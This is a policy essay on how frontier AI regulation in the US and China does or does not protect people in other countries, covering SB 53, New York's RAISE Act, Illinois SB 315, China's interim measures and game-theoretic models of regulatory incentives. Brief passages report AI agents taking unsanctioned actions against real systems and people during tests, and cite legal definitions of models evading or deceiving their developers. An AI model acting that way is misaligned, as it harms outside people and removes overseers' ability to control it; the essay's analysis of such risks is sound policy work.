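# The limits of AI regulation that relies on the few states where frontier models are built

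## Developer states, deployer states and the case for regulating at the source

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, are trained on very large amounts of text, images and other data so that others can build many different products on them. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable ones, and people in nearly every country use them or live with their effects. Rules on how a company trains and tests such a model mostly have to come from a government with authority over that company. For that part of AI safety, about 190 other governments therefore depend on what the US and Chinese governments require.

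The case for regulating at the source is that if a few companies in a few countries determine what the most capable models can do, a few good rules in those countries could protect everyone else. How far this holds depends on which models count as the most capable and who builds them.

### Two ways to draw the frontier

"Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies agreed to a definition like this at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), it covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines the term in nearly the same way. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing if better ones come out.

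Legislators tend to want something firmer, and several have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, as the law firm Kilpatrick (2025) notes. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer" under the law. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have additional obligations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

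Compute is not always a good proxy for capability. A company that trains efficiently can build a model close to the frontier while staying below the compute threshold, and a model can remain above the threshold long after newer models have surpassed it. For most countries, defining the frontier by compute or by capability makes no difference to whether they host a frontier developer, but it may for China.

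### Developer states and deployer states

The distinction between developers and deployers applies first to companies. In *Global AI Governance* (2024), Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer describe a developer as the firm that pays for the data, engineers and computing power behind a general-purpose model. They conservatively estimate that a model as capable as GPT-4 costs around $100 million. A deployer adapts the finished model to a use, such as screening job applicants.

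The AI Act leaves unclear how much fine-tuning turns a deployer into a developer (a "provider", in the Act's language). Hacker and colleagues would decide by whether the change alters the model's risks, so removing safety layers would count but standard fine-tuning would not. An earlier Californian bill instead treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. That threshold is easy to apply, but it misses cheap modifications that make a model dangerous.

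Hacker and colleagues then apply the distinction to countries. A developer state is home to the headquarters of frontier developers, so its government can regulate them directly. A deployer state uses and adapts frontier models but hosts no frontier developer. They suggest that there may be only two to four genuine developer states, and they class most of the world as deployer states. Between the two is a grey zone of countries whose companies might count as developers if they modify a model heavily enough. They also name Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates as home to a limited number of powerful models, often open-weight ones. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run or change it without the developer's consent.

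A test that one can apply case by case comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. On their rule, a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if no company with its headquarters there had, by 30 July 2026 and on published outside estimates, trained a model at or above California's 10^26 line. All the doubtful cases land on the deployer side:

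- France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere. Both companies train and release general-purpose models, and both fall below the line on estimated compute.
- South Korea backs several competing domestic consortia through a state project for a "sovereign" foundation model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls the results striking for the money, though not on a par with the best American and Chinese systems.
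- Britain is the awkward one. Google DeepMind is a London laboratory, but its parent company is American, which is presumably why Schwab and colleagues list Britain among the states without a frontier developer.
- The United Arab Emirates, which Hacker and colleagues had singled out for its models, also has no company over the line.

These states can still regulate training by their own companies, as French or European authorities can with Mistral. But such a rule would not apply to any model above the threshold unless it also bound companies abroad.

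### Where the models come from

Most counts of who builds AI models rely on one database, kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Its staff select "notable" models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are heavily cited. The database therefore doesn't cover every model, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, used a snapshot from February 2026. The database has grown since, and the South Korean science ministry's higher figures for the same year, which Brookings cites, come from a later version.

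The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's estimates of private investment. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, as Brookings points out, so the true gap is narrower than these estimates suggest. For computing power, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips ended up, and also counts the chips China makes for itself.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
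|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025, early count | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models released in 2025, later count | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | Brookings |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | The Next Web |
| Share of AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |

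The AI market is much more concentrated by country than by company, and concentration by country matters more for a regulator. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures AI markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models is spread over a dozen providers and scores only about 1,150. A rough calculation of the same index from Stanford HAI's counts of notable models gives about 900 by organisation and about 4,000 by country. Two or three producers of equal size would give a score similar to the country figure. Companies therefore compete a fair amount, but nearly all of that competition takes place under two governments.

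*SB 53 FAQs* named OpenAI and xAI, both American, as the only companies publicly known to have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run as of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. Chinese companies or other American ones may also have passed 10^26 without it being publicly known. Stanford HAI warns that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing basic facts about their largest models, and that recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute rest on estimates that nobody can fully check.

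China's standing as a developer state therefore rests on the relative definition. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, best known for food delivery, had released a model on a par with those OpenAI and Anthropic released in February. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are better-known Chinese developers. Chinese models are close enough to the frontier that Schwab and colleagues treat China and the United States as the two places where frontier models are built.

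Cost explains much of why so few countries build frontier models. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and on that trend will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which the same paper calls the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which is not far short of all the private AI investment that Stanford recorded in China for 2025. In 2025, Anthropic outspent two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), by more than ten to one on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

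Crossing California's threshold costs much less than staying at the frontier. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a training run of that size costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, which France, Canada or the Emirates could afford. A country could technically qualify as a developer state with one large run and still have nothing that competes with the leading models a year later.

### What training settles

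The case for regulating in the developer state rests on the fact that developers set what a model can do and which safeguards it carries before anyone builds a product on it. This stage is called the model layer. Large-scale training gives the model its abilities, and further training teaches it to refuse certain requests. Schwab and colleagues stress that every system built on the model inherits these abilities and safeguards, and that no single application reveals them, because one model serves so many purposes.

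Their example is sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, and the material can then turn up wherever people use the model. A deployer in Nairobi or Lima that builds a product on a rented model can filter requests, keep logs and turn customers away, but it cannot remove the ability from a model it does not hold. Its regulator, looking at one product, sees only the part of the model that the product uses.

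Some dangers also appear before there is any deployer to regulate. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A rule about products would not have applied to any of these events because they happened during testing.

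### The case for regulating at the source

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (Adan, 2023) gives three arguments for leaving the first moves to a few governments. Adan wrote the essay for the research organisation GovAI shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The first argument is that small groups reach agreement faster, while a large and varied group can slow a negotiation or cause it to fail. The second is that most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so agreement among them on responsible policies may be enough to deal with much of it. The third is that what a small group agrees can spread. The EU's data protection law became a model well beyond Europe, and a plan for a global minimum tax on companies began in the OECD and the G20 before more than 130 countries joined.

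The case depends mostly on the middle argument, which the facts about training make stronger than it was in Adan's account. A government that hosts a developer can demand its documents, enter its offices, fine it or hold up a release. Schwab and colleagues describe every other government as dealing with companies "it cannot license or tax". There are few such developers, and a high compute threshold keeps the number small, so a regulator could know each of them well. Because building the model is the main expense, a developer also has good reason to sell much the same trained model in every market. A safeguard that the home government requires during training then reaches other countries with the model, at no cost to them.

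Regulation at the source can protect people in other states without requiring those states to have an AI law, a testing laboratory or staff who can read a safety report. Many states have none of these. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, ten had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force, even though most of the twenty are richer and better staffed than the average state. If each government had to examine each model itself, dozens of them would repeat the same work, and people in the countries with the weakest administrations would get the least protection. Those people would benefit more from one competent inspection in California than from a domestic law that nobody can enforce.

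Adan set out the arguments for a small group fairly, then argued for bringing poorer countries in early. Her reasons were that AI capabilities tend to spread, that two earlier treaty efforts led by rich countries (on investment and on counterfeiting) seem to have faltered over exclusion, and that people affected by a rule should have some say in it. She objected mainly to stopping at the small group, and accepted that coordination among the leading developer countries is especially important, "at least for now".

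### Four premises

That proviso shows that the argument has conditions. Written out in full, there are four of them.

1. Developer states are willing. Their governments will put binding safety duties on their own companies, even though those companies bring in investment and national prestige, and even though a rival government may impose less.
2. Their rules last. New models arrive every few months, so a duty that one government enacts and the next repeals protects people only from the models released in between.
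3. Their rules protect people abroad. A legislature answers to its own voters and may write a law around harms to them. The duty has to attach to the model itself, or at least to cover harm wherever it happens.
4. Frontier capability stays with them. The companies under regulation have to go on accounting for most of the dangerous capability in the world. If developers elsewhere catch up, or if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, compliance by the leading companies settles less and less.

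The argument needs all four to hold at once, though each can hold partially. A law might last but cover only some kinds of harm, or bind every frontier developer in one of the two countries and none in the other. A useful measure is safety coverage, the share of developers, models, risks and affected people covered by a binding, enforced safety duty. A safeguard that a company adopts voluntarily may well help people, but it doesn't count towards coverage because the company can drop it.

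Where regulation by developer states does not cover them, deployer states have to rely on their own means. They can pass extraterritorial rules, which apply to conduct or companies outside their territory. The AI Act is one example, since it covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. Whether a foreign developer obeys depends on the state's leverage, meaning whatever it can give, withhold or impose that would make a foreign company or government change its conduct. Hacker and colleagues doubted that small states have much leverage over large technology companies, since these states can usually reach neither the people responsible nor the company's assets.

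## What developer states' rules require, and whom they protect abroad

A California safety rule can protect someone in Manila only through the company it binds. For example, to protect them from a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, the rule must apply to the company that trains the model, and the company must respond by changing the model or the checks around it. The version used in the Philippines must also include that change.

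A developer state's law can fail to protect people abroad in several ways. A model may fall below the law's compute threshold, or the law may apply only to domestic services. A covered company may only have to file a report, or it may be able to comply by running a filter on its own servers, between the user and the model. The filter can differ by country, and downloaded copies of the model don't include it. Downloaded copies do keep the refusals a company trains into the model, but someone who has the parameters can often train them out. If the company ignores the law, an official with the power to act has to find out and decide that the case is worth bringing.

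The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are a de facto national standard, because developers will run the same systems in those states and in the rest of the country. Developers have the same commercial reason to sell one model abroad, so foreign users are likely to get the safeguards built into it. This is probably the most reliable step in the argument that developer states' rules protect people abroad. The weaker step is what the rules require of the company in the first place.

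### The American state laws

California's SB 53 was the first of these laws and has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The start date was still 1 January 2027 in Public.Law's November 2026 copy of the state's code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. New York and Illinois also adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. The newest American acts are California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which date from September 2026 and concern AI auditors.

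| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Authority informed | Sanction | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in revenue | Follow a published safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
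| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly outside audit | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
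| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek a state designation | Show expertise and independence; report yearly | Government Operations Agency and Legislature | Loss of the designation | 1 January 2027; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Register; meet standards of independence | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the registry, referral to the Attorney General | 1 January 2029 |
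| China's generative AI measures | Services that generate content for the public in China | Keep content within state rules; correct the model when it breaks them | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service; no fines of their own | 15 August 2023 |

The three frontier laws mainly require developers to have a plan and follow it. California's law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

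The law lets each company decide what its framework contains, without specifying how much capability is too much, which safeguards are enough or when a company must hold a model back. A company faces a penalty if it doesn't apply the safeguards it promises, so one that promises little can comply by doing little. A company can also change its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording may be more useful to officials, but it doesn't set a minimum either.

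These duties still have some value for people abroad. The Californian legislature noted that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and the law now requires them to follow what they publish. A safeguard in a framework therefore counts towards safety coverage as long as it stays there. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three-state approach as the foundation for a national standard, which suggests that large developers can accept the duties.

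A smaller developer, with less than $500 million in revenue, does not need a framework. It must still publish a basic report on each frontier model and report critical incidents, but under all three laws only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a model above the threshold, publish nothing and face no fine under these provisions.

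Only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent firm to audit each large developer every year. The firm must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and with the developer's own framework, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds and safeguards are good enough.

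California's new acts deal with auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization". No developer has to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and bars unregistered ones starting in January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither act requires developers to change their models, but the acts could still help other governments if they produce auditors whose reports a small state can rely on without repeating the work.

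### Whose harm counts

All three frontier laws tie their main duties to "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
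- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

None of the definitions mentions where the victims live. Fifty-one deaths in Lagos count as much as fifty-one in Los Angeles, and a company that assessed only the risks to Americans would be misreading the law. The duties concern work the company does itself, such as assessing a model and publishing the results, so a state can apply them without enforcing anything abroad. This answers a developer who might argue that a state legislature can only have meant harm at home. For people in deployer states, these definitions are the most useful part of the three laws.

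The threshold for property damage is fixed at $1 billion, which is a bigger limitation abroad than at home. A cyberattack that shut down the banks of a small, poor country could be ruinous there and still cause less damage than that. The threshold for deaths and injuries doesn't have this problem.

The laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from catastrophic risk. If an American intelligence agency used a frontier model to attack a foreign network, harm to people who depended on that network would not count as long as the operation was lawful, presumably under American law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The state laws therefore offer no protection to foreign governments worried about the American government's use of these models.

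All three definitions also leave out harm that comes in many small cases. They don't cover sexual imagery of children, the example from Schwab and colleagues, or fraud against thousands of people in separate incidents, even if the total is enormous.

### Models that stay inside the company

The American laws cover models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must also review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house, and it sends the state a summary of its assessments about every three months. These rules protect people abroad who would never be customers, since a model can attack an outside system before the company has sold it.

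The rules on incidents are much narrower. Loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it on that ground until someone was killed or injured as a result. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

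In July 2026, developers and the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions by AI agents. None of the three laws would usually require a developer to report such an event unless it caused an injury or involved deception serious enough to meet the condition above.

New York's law is also limited to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model trained and used entirely in another state would fall outside it, but a Chinese model above the threshold would be covered if its developer offered it to New Yorkers.

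### Who hears of an incident, and who can act

No American state law expressly requires a developer or an agency to inform a foreign government. California's SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and Illinois allows nearly the same recipients. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a term that could include foreign regulators. The federal government could also warn an ally after hearing from a state, but the state laws don't oblige it to.

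One clause might do more to protect people abroad. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must, within 24 hours, tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". All three laws have this clause, and none requires the authority to be American. If the people in danger were in Kenya, the Kenyan police would seem an appropriate choice. But the clause also includes the words "as required by law", and a cautious company could probably satisfy it by calling the FBI.

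Incident reports and summaries on internal use are exempt from public-records laws, so a foreign regulator can't get them through a records request. It can read the anonymised summaries the states will publish annually, from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but officials must leave out anything that would compromise US national security. A foreign regulator can't depend on employees for information either. SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but its new protections don't mention foreign regulators.

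The laws create no remedy for victims, whether in California or abroad. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which punishes the company without compensating anyone. New York's act rules out private lawsuits under it, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois bill created no right to bring them. A victim abroad could still try an ordinary negligence claim in an American court, because the laws leave existing remedies in place. The developer's published framework might help show what the company knew about the risk. SB 813 makes an audit under its standards relevant, but not conclusive, in a case about harm from AI.

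Foreigners therefore depend on an official who answers to voters in one American state. The fines are also small. On Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, a $1 million fine would pay for about 15 minutes of the company's computing. The higher penalty for repeat violations, which the Illinois General Assembly set at $3 million, as New York did, would pay for about 40 minutes. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could hurt a company much more by damaging its reputation, and one case might list many violations. Still, a developer that wanted to break its framework for commercial reasons could afford the fine.

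### China's measures apply to the home market

China regulates services more than models. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other government bodies, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, with no compute or revenue threshold.

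Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. So a Chinese developer could keep a powerful model for internal use, or sell access to it only abroad, and have no obligations under the measures. The law firm Ashurst also asks whether "the public" includes business customers. If it doesn't, the exemption also covers services offered only to businesses in China.

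The measures also apply to foreign companies that serve people in China. Ashurst explains that Article 20 lets regulators take technical measures against a foreign service that doesn't comply, which in practice probably means blocking it. Chinese regulators can therefore protect people in China from an American model, but the measures don't require them to protect people in Kenya or Brazil from a Chinese one.

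Within China, providers' duties mainly concern content, which must uphold "core socialist values". Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion. Article 14 comes closest to requiring changes to the model. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem by retraining or similar means, and report to the authorities. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the final version dropped the fines in the draft. Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, regulators first encourage a company to correct itself, and suspend the service if it refuses or the violation is serious. Suspending a service in China doesn't remove a downloaded model from computers elsewhere.

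Two later sets of Chinese rules also deal with how a service treats its users. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025, and has had separate rules for services that imitate a human personality since July 2026. A developer can comply with the labelling rules in its Chinese app and still leave the labels out of its foreign one.

People abroad may still get some protection incidentally. If a Chinese company trains one model for all its markets, foreign users also get the behaviour it trained in to satisfy regulators at home. That includes refusing to incite terrorism, which is useful anywhere, and censorship that foreign users would not want. The Chinese measures do not require developers to test for help with weapons or for loss of control, the dangers at the centre of the American laws, so there is no reason to expect the exported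 model to include safeguards against them.

### Which duties carry over to other countries

Foreign users gain most when a duty makes the company change the model itself. The American laws do this only through the company's own framework. If the framework commits the company to train a model to refuse to help with pathogens, California can penalise the company for not doing so, and users everywhere get the more careful model. Protecting the model from theft also helps people everywhere, including those who never use it, because a thief would have no reason to keep its safeguards.

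Disclosure duties can help people abroad because American developers have to publish their frameworks and model reports on their websites. An official in Nairobi could use them to decide whether public hospitals should buy a model, or to ask the company why its tests covered only English. However, companies may redact trade secrets and anything sensitive for American national security. Publication makes a model safer only if somebody reads the documents and can put pressure on the company, and most deployer states have too little leverage to do that. The confidential reports, which contain the more worrying information, stay with American authorities.

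Safeguards outside the model are the least dependable for people abroad, because a company can set them country by country. These include filters, identity checks and bans on suspicious accounts, which run on the company's servers. SB 53 requires one framework for the company's frontier models but doesn't forbid such differences. The framework could provide for closer monitoring of accounts in the United States than in Indonesia, where the company may have few staff who speak the language. A risk assessment that properly covered harm abroad should identify this gap, but the company writes the assessment itself, and Illinois is the only state whose law requires it to bring in an auditor.

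## Why a developer state may weaken or withdraw its rules

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois can protect someone in Manila only while they stay in force. Each law has drawbacks for the state that passed it, such as slower companies and perhaps lost investment, and most of the people it protects can't vote there. A simple model shows when a government would want such a rule despite these drawbacks, and when it would drop the rule because a rival country has none.

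### When a rule is worth its cost to the state that makes it

Suppose a rule reduces the expected worldwide harm from frontier models by B. The state that makes the rule would have suffered a share s of that harm, so its own gain is sB. The state also loses c, which includes the business its companies lose and any advantage a rival country gains. A government that counts only its own gains and losses will regulate if sB is greater than c, but the world as a whole is better off with the rule whenever B is greater than c.

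Suppose a rule prevents harm worth B = 100 worldwide and the state that adopts it loses c = 40, so the world gains 60 overall. A state that would suffer 30% of the harm gains 30 and loses 40, so it declines to regulate, while a state that would suffer half of the harm gains 50 and regulates. A state gains from regulating only if its share of the harm is greater than c/B, which is 40% here.

Most large harms from AI would probably spread well beyond the country that built the model. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. If an engineered disease killed at the same rate everywhere, Americans would make up about 4% of the dead. If the United States bore the full cost of a rule to prevent this, the benefit to the world would have to be more than 25 times that cost before the country gained from acting alone. For damage to businesses and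 property, spread in proportion to economic output, the threshold would be about four times the cost. People who expect only moderate harm from frontier models will therefore conclude that the US government has little reason to regulate, while those who think a model could help kill hundreds of millions of people will consider the American share of the deaths reason enough.

The cost of the rule matters just as much. A state with a 15% share would gain 3 from a disclosure rule that reduced harm by 20, so the rule would be worth having if it cost 2. A power to keep dangerous models off the market might prevent far more harm, but would also cost companies far more. A developer state therefore has more reason to keep cheap duties than expensive ones. This fits the three state laws, which require published plans and incident reports.

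Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Judging by these numbers, "least interest" is slightly too strong, because a developer state can have a large interest in safety and still regulate less than the rest of the world would want.

### When a rival has no rules

The benefit of a rule also depends on what other developer states do. If American companies hold back a dangerous capability and Chinese companies release it a few months later, part of the protection is lost. Suppose an unregulated rival cancels 30% of the benefit. The state that would suffer half of the harm now gains 35 instead of 50 but still gives up 40, so it drops the rule.

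Now suppose two developer states face this choice, and each would suffer half of the harm. The first rule adopted reduces global harm by 70, and a second rule, adopted by the other state, reduces it by a further 100. Each state gets half the benefit of each reduction, whichever state's rule caused it, and loses 40 if it regulates. The table shows one state's net gain compared with neither state regulating.

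| | Rival regulates | Rival does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| State regulates | 45 | −5 |
| State does not regulate | 35 | 0 |

A state does better to regulate only if its rival also regulates. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, in which either both states regulate or neither does, and both states prefer the first. If regulating gains a state 10 when its rival also regulates and loses it 5 otherwise, a government should regulate when it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is better than one in three.

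That is a fairly hopeful situation, because two governments that trusted each other would not need anyone to enforce a deal. But it arises only if both states would suffer more than 40% of the harm, which leaves less than 20% for everybody else. If each would suffer 30%, both still prefer two sets of rules (a net gain of 11 each) to none, but a state that stays out while its rival regulates gains 21. Each is then better off without rules whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust is not enough, and each state would need a way to punish the other for cheating. Cheaper rules bring back the hopeful case, because they lower the share of the harm that each state must suffer for it to arise.

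Chatham House sees little sign that the United States or China will agree to a deal. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Inspections matter because a government can hardly be confident about rules it cannot check. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects some countries with shared interests to form clubs and harmonise their rules, and high stakes and differing interests to push others towards isolation. A club of allies would not help much with this problem if it left out either the United States or China.

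### How long two sets of rules last

Even if both governments regulate today, people elsewhere need them to keep doing so. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of keeping its rules from one year to the next. One government's rules then have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of lasting five years. If the two governments decide independently, the chance that both sets of rules last that long is about 35% (0.81^5).

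The two governments are unlikely to decide independently. A worldwide recession might lead both to loosen their rules at once, or a serious accident might persuade both to keep them. The assurance game suggests another link, since one government's repeal gives the other a reason to follow. The table shows the extreme case of each link.

| How the two decisions relate | Both sets survive five years | At least one survives |
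|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Both repeal in the same years, for the same outside reasons | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Each may repeal for its own reasons, and the other always follows | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When outside events make the two governments' decisions correlated, both sets of rules are more likely to last. When each government imitates the other, the chance that both sets last stays the same, but the chance that at least one lasts falls by more than half. A deployer state that hopes for at least one responsible developer state should therefore worry most about imitation.

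### The American federal record

The figure of 0.9 is only an assumption, and American federal policy has so far changed faster than it implies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes the order as addressing national security risks, unfair competition and disinformation, among other concerns. It imposed minimal binding constraints on how companies develop models, according to a Chatham House paper. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

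A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so a statute would probably last longer. The reversal was also easy to foresee. In December 2024, Hacker and colleagues noted Trump's promise to repeal the order and suggested that US states, especially Democratic ones, might respond with more rules of their own. Trump then repealed the order, and states responded with more rules.

In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. In the model, this is a claim that c is high because a rival has no comparable rules. But c depends on the rule, and the order does not distinguish between rules that cause short delays and rules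 that cause long ones. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so a safety test that delayed a release by two weeks would use up little of the lead, while a one-year delay would use up all of it.

### Federal moves against state laws

With no federal rules on how companies train frontier models, the state laws carry most of the weight, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override them. Lawyers call this preemption: a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it. Congress had already refused to go that far. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump's December order relied on executive powers instead:

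- The Attorney General had to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that passed them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that had no such law, or that promised not to enforce it.
- Two federal regulators had to look at ways in which federal rules could displace state ones.

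Two of Trump's complaints about state laws matter to people abroad. He objected that these laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders, which is how a Californian safeguard reaches people in the Philippines. He also asked for a list of laws that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, and the three frontier laws mostly require disclosure. The order called for a draft federal preemption law that would spare state rules on child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI, but it did not promise to spare rules on catastrophic risk.

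None of this has produced a federal statute. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a statement that a federal scheme overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

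Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken a law even without a court ruling. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to the public. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, and people abroad lost little because the law didn't deal with frontier models. But a state with a smaller budget than California's might well weaken a frontier-model law under similar pressure.

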